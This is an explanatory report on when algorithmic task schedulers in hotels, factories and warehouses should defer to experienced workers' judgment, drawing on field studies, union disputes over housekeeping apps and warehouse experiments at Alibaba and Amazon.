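# When algorithmic task schedulers should defer to experienced workers' judgment

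## What does a task scheduler decide, and what do experienced workers know that it does not?

A task scheduler is software that decides who does which task, in what order and when. Hotels use it to send housekeepers to rooms, warehouses to position staff, hospitals to divide patients among nurses, and ride-hailing companies to offer trips to drivers. Supervisors and planning clerks used to make these choices on a board or on paper, and many still do. Researchers treat task scheduling as a branch of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work.

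Many firms use software to instruct workers. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). About 90% of the American managers worked at firms with at least one such tool, compared with an average of 69% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 25% in Japan. This broad category covers tools that draw up work schedules, hand out activities or match clients to workers, and they need not use AI. For instance, *Charting the Automation of Hospitality* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023) reports that hotels use algorithmic management to forecast demand and track employees' tasks.

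### Assignment, order and timing

A task scheduler can decide who does each task (assignment), which task comes first (order), and when each task starts (timing). Timing matters whenever a task has to wait for something or somebody has to wait for the task. An employer can automate one of these decisions without automating the others. Under self-sequencing, for example, the software assigns a housekeeper eight rooms and the housekeeper chooses the order. Under dispatch, the software makes the decisions live, one task at a time.

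The software needs a list of tasks, an expected duration for each, and the people on shift. It also needs constraints, which are rules a schedule must not break, such as not putting one person in two places at once or sending a housekeeper into an occupied room. It then looks for a schedule that satisfies the constraints and scores well on an objective, the quantity its designers chose to minimise or maximise. Minimising guest waiting time can lead to a different schedule than minimising labor hours.

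The last part is the re-planning interval, which is how often the software recalculates the schedule. *Executing production schedules in the face of uncertainties* (Aytug, Lawley and colleagues, 2003) compares the options for factories. A continuous system re-plans after every recorded event, so a trivial event can disrupt work that people have already prepared. A periodic system re-plans at fixed times and does not respond to events in between, even those that make the current schedule impossible to carry out. Many factories combine the two, planning once a shift or once a day and re-planning early after a serious disruption. None of these systems can respond to an event that nobody has recorded.

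Scheduling models simplify the workplace. MacCarthy (2006), in *Organizational, systems and human issues in production planning, scheduling and control*, points out that classical models take the list of jobs as given and usually pursue a single objective, while real plants have several that compete or change quickly. MacCarthy also argues that it is often unrealistic to expect anyone to specify every constraint when making the schedule. McKay and Wiers (2006), in *The Human Factor in Planning and Scheduling*, list ten unstated assumptions in mathematical models, including that Monday is like any other day and that a worker or machine, once past the learning stage, produces about the same at all times.

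How much these simplifications matter depends on whether the schedule is advice or is enforced. Firms usually deploy algorithms as advice, which a person can accept, adjust or reject, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in *Management Science*. Enforcement means technical limits that stop people from departing from the instructions, such as an app that withholds the next task until the worker completes the current one. In highly automated plants, the schedule can drive the machine controllers directly. Even advice can be hard to decline, because some managers judge shop-floor staff by how far they strayed from the schedule, as Aytug and colleagues note.

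One of McKay and Wiers's cases shows how strictly enforcing a scheduling system's constraints can rule out a workable schedule. A factory's human scheduler wanted to run two jobs at the same time on one machine, which the database did not allow. But the machine was two stages bolted and welded together, and the running job needed only one of them, so with a little work the factory turned it into two machines. The plant's scheduling tool let users enter such assignments anyway, a feature McKay and Wiers call "the ability to lie to the computer". Users changed about 30% of the daily reports, some of them only slightly.

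### Local knowledge and tacit knowledge

The classic account of why a central planner lacks such facts is Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which is about planning whole economies. Hayek distinguished scientific knowledge from "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing of a machine that stands partly idle, a colleague's underused skill, or a surplus stock that could tide a firm over an interruption. Statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The planner therefore has to leave the decision to the "man on the spot" or make it with that person's active cooperation.

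Hayek's argument applies to a hotel by analogy. "Room 404, vacant, 30 minutes" is a statistic in his sense, because it treats the room as an average room. The argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 1945, since a housekeeper with a phone can report missing linen in seconds. It now applies more to facts nobody thinks to send or ask for than to facts that fit in a message.

Hayek also argued that the person on the spot cannot decide well from local facts alone and needs information about the wider system. In a market, people get that information from prices. A hotel housekeeper cannot learn from prices that a guest is about to arrive early, so that information has to come from the front desk or the scheduler.

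Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. His standard example was recognizing a face, since a person can pick out a friend among thousands without being able to say how. Tacit judgment at work is similar in that a worker uses skill and situational knowledge well but has not put, or cannot fully put, them into words or data. This differs from the knowledge of Hayek's man on the spot, who could often explain himself if someone asked, because even a long explanation from Polanyi's expert could leave out what matters.

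### What McKay saw in factories

Kenneth McKay, a Canadian researcher, studied professional factory schedulers. In *Job-Shop Scheduling Theory* (1988), he and two colleagues drew on a preliminary field study to argue that the theory applies only to static situations that behave like its models. McKay then carried out two six-month field studies, one in a circuit-board factory. His team compared formal and informal practice there in *‘Common sense’ realities of planning and scheduling in printed circuit board production* (1995).

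According to McKay and Wiers, the circuit-board scheduler kept several schedules at once: a political one for public view, a realistic one, an idealistic one, and an optimistic one that went to the production line by word of mouth. He used more than a hundred rules of thumb to anticipate trouble. He also tried to change the problem itself, including the capacity, the customer demand and even the technical characteristics of the machines. An algorithm that puts a fixed list of jobs in order can do none of this.

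At one factory, McKay recorded about 250 non-routine decisions and the information used to make them. The information included operators' skill, motivation and absences, machines' age and condition, company politics and gossip. In one case, the human scheduler fixed a job's place in the schedule because of a crew's attitude during training, which mattered for one job on a single day's shift. In another, he kept critical jobs away from a worker with an alcohol problem.

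Most of this extra information could in principle have gone into a computer, but McKay judged that roughly 30% could not, at least not easily or legally. The estimate comes from a single case study, but it suggests that better data entry would have closed much of the gap between the model and the factory and left a substantial part open. As the alcohol case shows, a fact that improves the schedule may be one that the employer has no business recording. An informal scheduler who acts on such gossip also answers to nobody if it is false.

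About 10% of all the scheduler's decisions were exceptions. Most arose from ordinary events, such as a broken machine or a wrong part, but the solution differed almost every time. Later fieldwork is consistent with this. MacCarthy summarises a 2004 study of schedulers in several industries who spent little time generating schedules, because a computer system usually did that. They spent most of their time gathering and checking information, negotiating, and making sure the plan could be carried out. Larco, Fransoo and Wiers (2018), in *Scheduling the scheduling task*, observed seven schedulers over nineteen eight-hour shifts and found that outside events or people triggered most of their activities.

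This is good evidence of what experts pay attention to, but much weaker evidence that they decide well. McKay and Wiers acknowledge that the research is too meager for general, quantitative predictions. They also cite a study of four schedulers at a truck maker who ran equal production units in quite different ways. Some of the schedulers' actions helped in the short term but hurt later. All these experts were also planners, whereas a housekeeper or a nurse works to a plan someone else has made. The factory scheduler learned what such workers knew by walking around and talking to them, and an employer who replaces that scheduler with software may lose this way of collecting their knowledge.

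### Facts, skills and interests

People often say that a worker "knows better" than the software, but they can mean at least three different things, which call for different remedies.

Some of what experienced workers know is information that the scheduler lacks but they could state, such as that the linen has not arrived or the lift is out of order. Workers could report it through a button, a message or an answer to a well-timed question. The software may well then use it better than the worker would, because it can compare many more schedules. Collecting such reports is an old idea. According to Aytug and colleagues, Henry Gantt thought the planning chart now named after him was less useful than another chart, on which floor workers reported why the plan had not worked out.

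Some of what experienced workers know is skill that is hard to state. An experienced housekeeper can glance into a room and tell that it needs an hour's work without being able to list the signs. Adding boxes to a form captures little of this knowledge. The employer can leave the decision to the worker, or try to learn the pattern from what good workers do. A worker who cannot explain a judgment can still report its result ("that one is an hour"), which sometimes partly solves the problem. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a similar method for inventory management by Flicker (2025). Managers give a forecast, and software corrects it for bias and turns it into a probability distribution of demand. Across eight experiments, some using images and sounds as signals, the method beat both the managers' own orders and the algorithmic benchmarks,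 which suggests that reading a signal well and choosing the right action are separate abilities.

Some of it is preference or interest. A housekeeper may dislike pushing a heavy cart between floors, want to leave on time, or hope that somebody else gets the dirty room. These wants are legitimate, but they are not information about how to reach the hotel's objective, so neither adding a data field nor deferring to expertise deals with them properly. They belong in negotiation over workloads, pay and the objective itself. Employers create some of these interests through the incentives they set, which Aytug and colleagues warn may lead shop-floor staff to override the schedule.

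Logs rarely record why a worker overrode the scheduler. If a housekeeper skips a room, the log shows only the skip, whether the reason was missing linen, experienced judgment or a sore back.

### An invented example: eight rooms on two floors

In an invented example, a housekeeper starts at 9:00 a.m. with eight empty rooms to clean, 301 to 304 on the third floor and 401 to 404 on the fourth. The scheduler allows 30 minutes for each room and 10 minutes for each change of floor. New guests for all eight rooms arrive at 1:00 p.m. The scheduler orders the rooms by when the previous guests left, earliest first: 301, 401, 402, 302, 404, 303, 304, 403. That order requires five floor changes, so by the scheduler's time estimates the work ends at 1:50 p.m.

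The housekeeper knows two things that the software has no record of. Room 404 is badly soiled and will take 60 minutes, and work on the fourth floor can't start until clean linen arrives there at 10:30. The housekeeper would therefore clean the third floor first, then 401, 402 and 403, and finish with 404.

A guest's waiting time is the number of minutes after 1:00 until the room is ready.

| Room | Ready, software's order | Guest waits | Ready, worker's order | Guest waits |
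|---|---|---|---|---|
| 301 | 9:30 | 0 | 9:30 | 0 |
| 302 | 12:10 | 0 | 10:00 | 0 |
| 303 | 2:00 | 60 | 10:30 | 0 |
| 304 | 2:30 | 90 | 11:00 | 0 |
| 401 | 11:00 | 0 | 11:40 | 0 |
| 402 | 11:30 | 0 | 12:10 | 0 |
| 403 | 3:10 | 130 | 12:40 | 0 |
| 404 | 1:20 | 20 | 1:40 | 40 |
| **Finish / total wait** | **3:10** | **300 min** | **1:40** | **40 min** |

Cleaning takes 270 minutes in either order. The software's order adds 50 minutes of floor changes and 50 minutes of idle time on the fourth floor, from 9:40 to 10:30, for a total of 370 minutes. The worker's order adds only one floor change, for a total of 280 minutes. No order can be faster, because any order needs 270 minutes of cleaning and at least one floor change. Even the fastest order ends at 1:40, so whoever gets the last room must wait 40 minutes.

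The numbers in this example were chosen so that the worker does better, but 40 of the 90 minutes saved required no private information. They come from avoiding four floor changes. The software had the data to do this, but its objective gave floor changes no weight. Correcting the objective would not be enough, because a scheduler that minimised floor changes could still start on either floor. If it started on the fourth, the housekeeper would wait for linen until 10:30 and again finish at 3:10, and the guests would wait 340 minutes in total, which is longer than before.

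Cleaning the soiled room, 404, earlier in the fourth-floor sequence would leave the finishing time unchanged and add 10 minutes to the total wait. So knowing about the linen, which anyone could report in a text message, is far more useful here than the trained assessment of room 404. On another day the assessment could be more useful.

Now suppose the front desk has promised room 402 to a guest who arrives at 11:30, and only the software has a record of the promise. Under the software's order, that guest doesn't wait. Under the worker's order, the guest waits 40 minutes, and the total rises to 80. If someone tells the housekeeper about the promise, the housekeeper can clean 402 before 401. The room is then ready at 11:40, so the guest waits 10 minutes and the total is 50. The housekeeper still finishes at 1:40.

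## What happened when software took over the order of hotel room cleaning?

Before hotels bought scheduling software, a room attendant usually started the day with a list of rooms on a clipboard and chose the order in which to clean them. In many hotels, software now sets that order. The best-documented product is HotSOS Housekeeping, from the travel-technology company Amadeus. According to Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*, Amadeus claimed in a 2021 promotional video that more than 70% of global hotel brands relied on its HotSOS products, which include the housekeeping app.

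### How the software ranks rooms

HotSOS Housekeeping began as the Room Expeditor, or REX, made by the Miami company MTech. Lodging Magazine described REX as a point-based system that used guests' expected arrival and departure times, their VIP status and room size. Hospitality Technology's *Gaylord Opryland Anticipates $220K in Annual Housekeeping Savings with iPhone, iPod Touch* adds more inputs, such as whether the guest is leaving or staying another night and whether the hotel has marked the room as a rush. The current app uses similar data. Its algorithm ranks the rooms to clean based on checkouts, requests for early check-in and VIP status, Proof News reports.

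The ranking changes during the day. When a guest checks out, the room becomes available for a full clean, and an early arrival or a VIP booking can move it up the list. The attendant presses one button when starting a room and another when finishing it, then checks the phone for the next one. None of these descriptions mentions the distance between rooms, but they aren't presented as complete lists of inputs.

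Hotels have good reason to want such a ranking. Departing guests like to leave late and arriving guests like to come early, which leaves less time for cleaning, as Hotel Executive's *MTech's REX Rolls Out at Bardessono Hotel* explains. How fast a hotel can get a room ready may decide whether it gets a walk-in guest's booking, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hotel housekeeping on demand*. Through the app, an attendant on the fourteenth floor can learn within seconds that a guest is waiting in the lobby.

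### What a credit measures

The ranking determines the order of the work, while credits, which are units of workload, determine the amount. Amadeus' *Attendant console overview* explains that managers can set each attendant's daily goal in credits, minutes or surface area, and that functions such as automatic assignment depend on that goal.

Hotels define a cleaning credit differently. Luz Nuñez, who works at a resort near Palm Springs, told Proof News that she must earn 420 credits a day, each representing roughly a minute in a room, which adds up to about seven hours of cleaning. Other hotels give about one credit per room, with extra credit for checkouts, trashed rooms, large suites or travel between floors. Where a hotel gives no credit for travel, attendants get no credit for the extra time a zigzag route takes.

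Nuñez said that before the app, a "do not disturb" sign gave her time to clean the next room more thoroughly. Now, when she logs the sign, another room appears. She also logs her legally required break but keeps working because she fears missing the goal. The credits don't reflect whether children have wet the bed or festival guests have left glitter in the carpet.

Changing the order of rooms can't solve the problem when the work takes longer than the shift. Jennifer Black, an attendant at the Flamingo in Las Vegas, told Fortune (2023) that she typically cleaned 13 checkout rooms a day, at 30 to 45 minutes each. That adds up to six and a half hours at 30 minutes a room but nine and three-quarters at 45, which is too long for an eight-hour shift in any order.

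### What attendants did with the clipboard

Kat Payne, a housekeeper at the Philadelphia Marriott Downtown, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2018 how she had ordered her rooms when she worked from paper. She cleaned occupied rooms in the morning, because they were quick and guests liked to come back to a clean room, and did the checkouts afterward. Her colleague Edith Santos, with 24 years at the hotel, watched for guests leaving and went in once they had gone. Neither could work this way under the app, which showed at most a few assignments at a time. Attendants might push a cart to the far end of the floor only to find a guest who wanted them to come back later. Other guests complained that housekeepers had skipped their rooms.

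Santos had private information because she could see the guest leave, which the scheduler couldn't detect. Since the early days of REX, some hotels have collected part of this information automatically. The 62-room Bardessono Hotel in California linked REX to its room-automation system so that the software alerted staff when a room was free to clean during a guest's stay, according to Hospitality Technology's *Motion Detectors Speed Room Turns at Bardessono Hotel*. A sensor can detect that a room is empty, but it may not distinguish a guest who has gone out for the day from one who has gone down to breakfast.

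Payne's order served the guests who were staying, but it may have left arriving guests waiting for the rooms she cleaned last. A Maryland resort using a rival app, Optii, could instead send housekeepers to vacated rooms first, according to eWeek's *Maryland Resort Cleans Up With Optii Mobile Housekeeping App*. To choose between these orders, the hotel has to decide whose waiting counts for more, and knowing the corridor well doesn't settle that.

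The most common complaint was about zigzagging. The hospitality union UNITE HERE asked more than 100 housekeepers to record their assignments. Its statement to a Senate forum (UNITE HERE, 2023) described one housekeeper with 11 rooms, five on one floor and six on another. The program had her alternate between the floors four times and switch wings three more times, when one change of floor would have been enough. This example shows that such routes occur but not how often, because the union picked it and gave no average.

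A better objective would remove much of this walking, as in the invented eight-room example. The Optii app started with the order in which staff would walk down the hall, then moved rush rooms ahead.

The same logs also showed that some housekeepers had most of their checkouts early in the shift, a problem that is harder to fix centrally. Checkouts need a full linen change and a deeper clean, so attendants who choose their own order typically alternate them with lighter rooms to rest strained muscles. Only the worker knows how tired their back is at 11 a.m. Avoiding strain is in the worker's own interest, but also in the interest of a hotel that has to pay for injuries and replace people who quit.

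### Did the software make hotels more productive?

In a promotional video quoted by Proof News, Amadeus claimed that its HotSOS Housekeeping software raised housekeepers' productivity "by double digits" and saved hotels an average of $166 per room per year. The claimed savings came from more rooms cleaned, incidents prevented and less printing. Amadeus' case study *Hyatt Regency Montreal* claims a much smaller productivity gain of 3.5% at the 605-room hotel. The chief financial officer of Host Hotels and Resorts, which owned a minority stake in the Philadelphia Marriott, told investors in 2017 that productivity was up and credited a technology tool with deploying housekeeping labor more efficiently.

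These claims come from a seller and an investor, and they don't isolate the effect of the cleaning order. In Montreal, REX replaced hard-to-read printed boards, radio calls and constant manual updates. Any of those changes could have saved time by itself. A hotel could keep the messaging and the live room status and still let attendants choose which room to clean next.

Many attendants value those functions. Flores, a housekeeper at the same resort as Nuñez, told Proof News that she finds it handy to have her assignments in a list and to reach her supervisor by pressing a button. If she needs a bedsheet, she asks for it in the app. She also said she rushes to a room when she gets an instruction in the app, and she dismissed the complaints.

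Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of similar attendants cleaning similar rooms, some in the software's order and some in their own. Russell Sage Foundation's *Algorithmic Management in Hotel Housekeeping* describes research on the adoption, use and effects of these systems as limited. The foundation awarded $75,000 for interviews and a national survey, which can show how widely hotels enforce the order and how attendants fare, but not which order gets rooms ready sooner.

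### What attendants told researchers

*Designing for Wellbeing* (Spektor, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the attendants' perspective. Between 2020 and 2022, the researchers held workshops, interviews and design sessions with 75 attendants, all women and union members. Three workshops drew 69 participants. Five attendants who knew the technology especially well then each took part in two individual sessions, where they proposed changes and reviewed mock-ups. The researchers refer to the app by a pseudonym, "UpKeep".

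Union staff recruited the participants, most of whom were already working to change their workplaces, and a UNITE HERE researcher co-wrote the paper. The study is therefore a good source on how the app can go wrong and what experienced attendants would prefer. It can't show how common the problems are, and attendants who struggle with the technology might have raised different ones.

Most participants worked under settings that didn't let them reorder their rooms. The strictest settings showed one room at a time, which many found stressful. Some attendants had developed routines that ran across several rooms, such as changing all the linen first and returning later for the bathrooms. A fixed order disrupts these routines even if the attendant has been assigned the right rooms.

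The app also did not record some of the work. Guests stopped attendants in the hallway, the front desk gave verbal instructions, and attendants delivered supplies when the housemen, who normally do that, were short-staffed. One attendant, Dulce, described guests who had declined service but still asked for towels and fresh sheets. Their rooms were often not on her list, but she felt she couldn't refuse. Time spent this way can look like slow cleaning in the app's records. Front-desk staff also sometimes entered a request an hour late, so the app showed that the attendant had already had it for an hour, and she got into trouble.

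Even a fact as simple as missing linen can fail to reach the scheduler. Before the app, attendants ran between closets and sometimes took supplies from one another. Many now report shortages through its chat function, which is a real improvement, but reporting could still cause friction at work. One attendant hesitated to report shortages at all because her colleagues would then have to "run around like crazy". Another, Maria, stopped work on a room until the linen came and got into an argument with her supervisor over unfinished rooms.

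Which rooms the app assigned mattered as well as their order. Many attendants have a "station", a block of rooms they regularly clean, and they know its outlets, closets and returning guests. Whenever the app sent one attendant to an unfamiliar checkout room, she couldn't tell when it had last been deep-cleaned, so she deep-cleaned it. A hotel could show the date of the last deep clean on the screen, which would replace some of the knowledge she lost by leaving her station.

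### Why attendants rejected a reject button

Some participants suggested that extra rooms should arrive as requests, which an attendant could accept or reject. The researchers mocked up the idea, but in the second round of sessions the attendants concluded that they couldn't use it. They feared losing their jobs if they rejected a supervisor's assignment, and they didn't want to burden their colleagues. "There's too much to do," one said, and if she didn't do a room, someone else would have to. Spektor and colleagues add that junior attendants could end up with the rooms that senior ones refused.

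These were union members, many of them shop stewards and organizers, so a new hire without a union would probably find the button even harder to use. A hotel with such a button should also be careful when interpreting its data, because a long record of accepted assignments could mean that the assignments were sensible or that nobody dared to refuse.

The participants preferred narrower options. An attendant could decline a room that required overtime, since personal circumstances vary and that refusal is easier to justify. She could also mark a room as impossible to complete and pick a reason, such as missing supplies. The app would then send a ticket to whoever could fix the problem. This would leave a record for a grievance hearing without her having to refuse anything.

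Every participant wanted to choose the order of her rooms. This avoids much of the trouble with the reject button, because an attendant who cleans 304 before 301 still cleans both, so no colleague gets an extra room. However, a guest may have to wait longer for 301.

### A hotel that gave the order back

For *Working Together* (2025), Spektor, Fox and colleagues studied a hotel where attendants already had this right. In May 2023 they spent three days at a unionized, mid-sized hotel on the West Coast and interviewed 60 people, including 37 attendants, seven housemen and six housekeeping managers. The hotel had used UpKeep for about 15 years. Each attendant cleaned 14 rooms a day, usually on half of one floor, with the cart already there.

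The hotel restored self-sequencing with a workaround. It gave all rooms the same priority points, and the union contract let attendants press "come back later" until they reached the room they wanted. The 2023 study had described self-sequencing as a feature that most hotels left switched off, but the later study found that the app didn't support it directly. The later study drew on a visit to see the app in use, which the pandemic had prevented for the earlier one, but hotels configure the app so differently that the two could both be right. Either way, letting attendants choose the order required the hotel's permission and little or no new software.

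Managers kept some control. Attendants still had to clean high-priority VIP rooms when the app assigned them and report each room as soon as they finished it. Many preferred to clean several rooms and enter them together, because typing took time and their hands were often wet or gloved. Supervisors reprimanded them for this, with some reason. The front desk can't give a waiting guest a clean room that the system still lists as dirty, so attendants who choose their own cleaning order should still report each room promptly.

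The hotel also kept a person in charge of extra assignments, which most hotels let UpKeep hand out automatically. When guests declined service, a dispatcher called Dana gave attendants replacement rooms from a list of 33 unassigned ones. She knew all 38 attendants on shift by voice and took their seniority and sections into account. But she sometimes had no more information than the software. Of several replacement rooms she offered one attendant, three turned out to have "do not disturb" signs too. Attendants complained that dispatching was slow and that their requests seemed to go unanswered.

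Managers often helped with a trashed room without changing its credits in the app, which left a false record of how much work the room had taken and who had done it. If an employer later used those records to estimate cleaning times, the estimates would be wrong.

Spektor and colleagues call self-sequencing, in which attendants choose the order they clean rooms, a clear example of human input that improves operations. They say they measured no causal effects, so this claim rests on what people at one hotel told them and what they saw there. Attendants said they used the freedom to respond to guests, plan routes and space out hard rooms.

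*From Rhythms to Stop, Drop and Roll* (2025), a conference paper based on extensive interviews and other qualitative data from hotel housekeeping, argues that software's effect on workers' discretion over a task depends on where the software enters the work process, how uncertain the task is, and how prominent or frequent it is. The cases above fit this account. The app intervenes between rooms, so an attendant can still decide how to scrub a bath but may lose the choice of where to go next. That choice comes up more than a dozen times a day and depends on things that change by the hour, such as a guest's departure or a late linen delivery, so a fixed answer is often out of date.

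### The Las Vegas dispute

The largest known reversal happened in Las Vegas. Elsa Roldan's hotel on the Strip began using the HotSOS app in 2019. She told Proof News that it sent her across several floors after checkouts, that she had to push a loaded cart into crowded elevators, and that she sometimes spent 20 minutes traveling through the hotel. That year the Culinary Workers Union, which represents about 60,000 hotel workers in Las Vegas and Reno, raised the issue with the Strip's biggest employers. Its newsletters describe a fight with MGM Resorts that lasted several years.

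Housekeepers went to about a dozen meetings with hotel managers and described their routes. The union appealed to the employers' own interest in efficiency. Ted Pappageorge, its secretary-treasurer, recalled showing the company that attendants were crisscrossing the hotel and that it was "losing efficiency". His account comes from one side of the dispute, and any figures the employers may have had are not public.

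The union reached agreements with major Strip employers in late 2022. According to union officials, the employers agreed to use a software feature that mostly keeps attendants near their stations. Attendants also regained the right to choose the order of their assigned rooms. Roldan said that if they see a vacant room that isn't on their digital list, they can clean it. This goes further than choosing the order, because attendants can clean rooms that the scheduler assigned to someone else or to nobody.

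The software still assigns rooms and times how long Roldan takes to clean one and reach the next, although the union got its location tracking switched off. The two main changes solve different problems. Keeping attendants near their stations corrects the assignments, and would reduce walking even if the software still chose the order. Letting attendants choose the order allows them to respond to things the software has no data on. Since the employers introduced both changes together, it would be unclear which one had caused any fall in walking time after 2022.

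The union has since reached agreements over HotSOS with the other casino resorts where it has members. Unions elsewhere have used the Las Vegas wording as a template to start bargaining, according to Ben Begleiter, the UNITE HERE research director who co-wrote both studies of UpKeep. In *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*, submitted to a Senate committee, Aramayo (2025) counted around one hundred agreements on new technology across hundreds of worksites, including casinos, stadiums and universities as well as hotels. Aramayo asks for "guidance instead of mandate", meaning that the program would recommend an order and explain it, and the worker could change it.

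Unions have changed these systems through more than formal contracts. *Building Power From the Bottom‐Up*, a 2026 article by Hye Jin Rho, Christine Riordan and three colleagues, identifies three strategies that union leaders use in hotel housekeeping. The first is helping members build skills and work out together how the technology affects their jobs. The second is consulting and negotiating with management, and the third is adapting collective action to the technology. Some of the resulting changes become new workplace rules. The workshops in the 2023 study are a small example of the first strategy, since attendants learned from one another about features and workarounds they had never heard of.

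The union and the vendor largely agree that the trouble comes from how hotels set up the app. Amadeus told The Philadelphia Inquirer that each hotel can adapt the app to its needs and that it offers to send staff to help. Aramayo likewise blames "management decisions (or indecisions)" about configuration rather than anything inherent in the software. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, according to Proof News, and attendants without one usually have little say in their hotel's settings.

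## Why do warehouse workers and managers depart from the software's instructions?

A hotel's housekeeping log records that an attendant skipped a room but not why. Researchers know more about why warehouse workers and managers depart from the software's instructions. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has let researchers run randomized experiments on its instructions to workers, and in 2026 reporters obtained internal documents and messages about staffing software at Amazon.

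### Two reasons to take a different box

Software at Alibaba's warehouses prescribes which items a packer puts together, in what order and in which box. It is designed to use as much of each box's volume as possible. This is not strictly scheduling, because the packer already has the task, but a packer, like a housekeeper, can know things the software has no data on.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages and that these departures made packing slower. Packers typically took a larger box than the software prescribed, which also costs more in materials, according to the Kellogg School of Management's summary of the paper.

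Sun and colleagues distinguish two types of departure. An information deviation happens when the worker has information that the algorithm lacks and can therefore find a better solution. For example, the software may use the dimensions of an uncompressed down jacket, while the packer knows that the jacket can be squashed into a smaller box than the one prescribed.

A complexity deviation happens when an instruction is hard to follow exactly. Suppose twelve oddly shaped items fit the prescribed box in only one arrangement. A packer who can't find that arrangement, or doesn't want to spend two minutes looking, uses the next larger box. Olin Blog's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* says that large numbers of items and unusual shapes make a box complex to pack.

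Sun and colleagues define complexity deviations broadly, by workers' "aversion, inability, or discretion", so the category includes packers who cannot follow the instruction as well as those who would rather not. These deviations are not always mistakes. If two minutes of a packer's time cost more than the extra cardboard, the larger box is cheaper, but an algorithm based only on box volume will still prescribe the smaller one.

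### Planning around the packers

Sun and colleagues changed the instructions rather than make packers comply. Their algorithm uses machine learning to predict which packages a worker is likely to move to a larger box, and prescribes a larger box for these "targeted" packages from the start. This presumably saves time when the packer would have tried the smaller box and then switched anyway. It uses more box material, but Olin Blog reports that the savings from fewer delays exceed the added cost.

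The researchers tested the algorithm from August 27 to September 9, 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. They randomly assigned orders, not workers, to the new algorithm or to Alibaba's original one, so differences in packers' skill are unlikely to explain the results. On targeted packages, the share that packers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Kellogg's summary gives slightly different switching rates, 30.1% and 24.5%.

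Switching fell partly because the algorithm now prescribes the box a packer would have chosen, which reduces recorded departures even if nobody works differently. The drop in packing time is better evidence because it measures the work itself. It applies only to targeted packages, so the percentage gain across the whole warehouse must have been smaller. At Alibaba's scale, that gain could still save more than $2.6 million a year, according to Olin Blog.

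Packers must often switch boxes because of regular features of the orders, which an employer can deal with centrally. In the experiment, a model picked out packages in advance, and under the old algorithm packers switched boxes on these at about five times the overall rate of departures. The model could hardly have found them if the cause were always something that only the packer could see at the bench.

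This method anticipates workers' behavior but does not defer to it. The software still chooses the box, taking the packer's likely reaction into account. Deference would mean letting the packer choose the box on those orders, which the experiment didn't test. The difference matters when the behavior is a bad habit. If packers took large boxes out of carelessness, a model trained on their past choices would learn to prescribe large boxes, and the warehouse would waste cardboard.

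An algorithm that anticipates workers' departures from its instructions can also fail to use a worker's better solution. The new algorithm predicts when packers will switch to larger boxes, so it doesn't help a packer who knows that the jacket will squash flat and fit in a smaller one. Zhang and his co-authors wrote that AI should support people's decisions "while always empowering human judgment, oversight and discretion". Packers in the experiment had that discretion in the sense that they could still take another box, and they did so for almost a quarter of the targeted packages.

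Hotels could use the same approach. If attendants tend to finish a floor before moving to the next, a scheduler could predict that and give the front desk realistic times for each room, without changing who decides the order.

### Do workers resist instructions because they come from software?

Another experiment at Alibaba suggests that workers do not generally dislike taking orders from a machine, though some might depart from instructions for that reason. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, studied pickers, who collect the products on a "pick list" from the aisles, for 15 days in 2019. Half of them received each list by scanning a barcode, apparently from an algorithm, and the other half from a human distributor who, according to Olin Blog, was secretly following the same algorithm.

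The pickers who thought an algorithm had assigned their lists rated the process as fairer, by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations. They were also 15.56% to 17.86% more efficient, measured by the number of items on a list and the time taken. The lower figure adjusts for the workers' demographics, the time of day and the workload, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. The effect lasted beyond each worker's first day in the experiment, and Bai and colleagues found similar results in a second field experiment with other warehouse workers.

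The source of a list matters because some lists have heavier items or more walking, and pickers worry that a person who hands them out will play favorites. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, which draws on an interview with Bai, attributes the gain to workers' belief that the procedure was fair, since the lists were equally hard in both groups. The gain was larger among workers who cared more about how difficult their lists were.

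The experiment had only 50 workers, which the researchers caution is a small sample. An effect of about 16% is surprisingly large for a change in who appears to hand out the list, and it would be unwise to expect it in every warehouse. The wider evidence is divided. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) places this experiment among studies in which productivity rose because workers valued an AI manager's consistency and impartiality, and contrasts them with studies in which workers cared more about respect or empathy.

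The human distributor in this experiment couldn't use any knowledge of the pickers. A real supervisor might give a lighter list to someone with a sore shoulder, which could help that picker but look like favoritism to another. So the results don't show that an algorithm assigns work better than a supervisor. Bai and colleagues measured speed and perceived fairness, not overrides, but their findings make it harder to attribute overrides to a general dislike of software.

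### How Amazon's workers protect their rate

*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes departures that have more to do with how the employer measures work. The two-year study of Amazon's fulfillment centers, the warehouses where workers store, pick and pack orders, began in 2020. Cheon read posts in three online communities run by the workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 centers in 12 American states. None was a manager, and the researchers didn't observe work inside the warehouses. Workers use these communities to trade tips, so the study may make workarounds look more common than they are.

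Amazon judges these workers by their "rate", the number of tasks they complete per hour. A newly hired picker is expected to handle more than 200 units an hour, and the figure can reach 420 in peak season, according to posts in the communities. Scanners record the time between scans. After a few minutes without a scan, the system can log "time off task", which the worker may have to explain to a manager.

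Workers said the rate doesn't allow for bulky items and falls when a conveyor breaks down. The system also can't automatically track some necessary jobs, such as restocking stations, clearing empty containers or training new colleagues. One worker who trains others has to enter a labor code by hand, because otherwise the computer would show her doing nothing. Managers decide whether to accept a worker's explanation for a low rate or a gap in recorded activity, and several workers said it helps to be on good terms with them.

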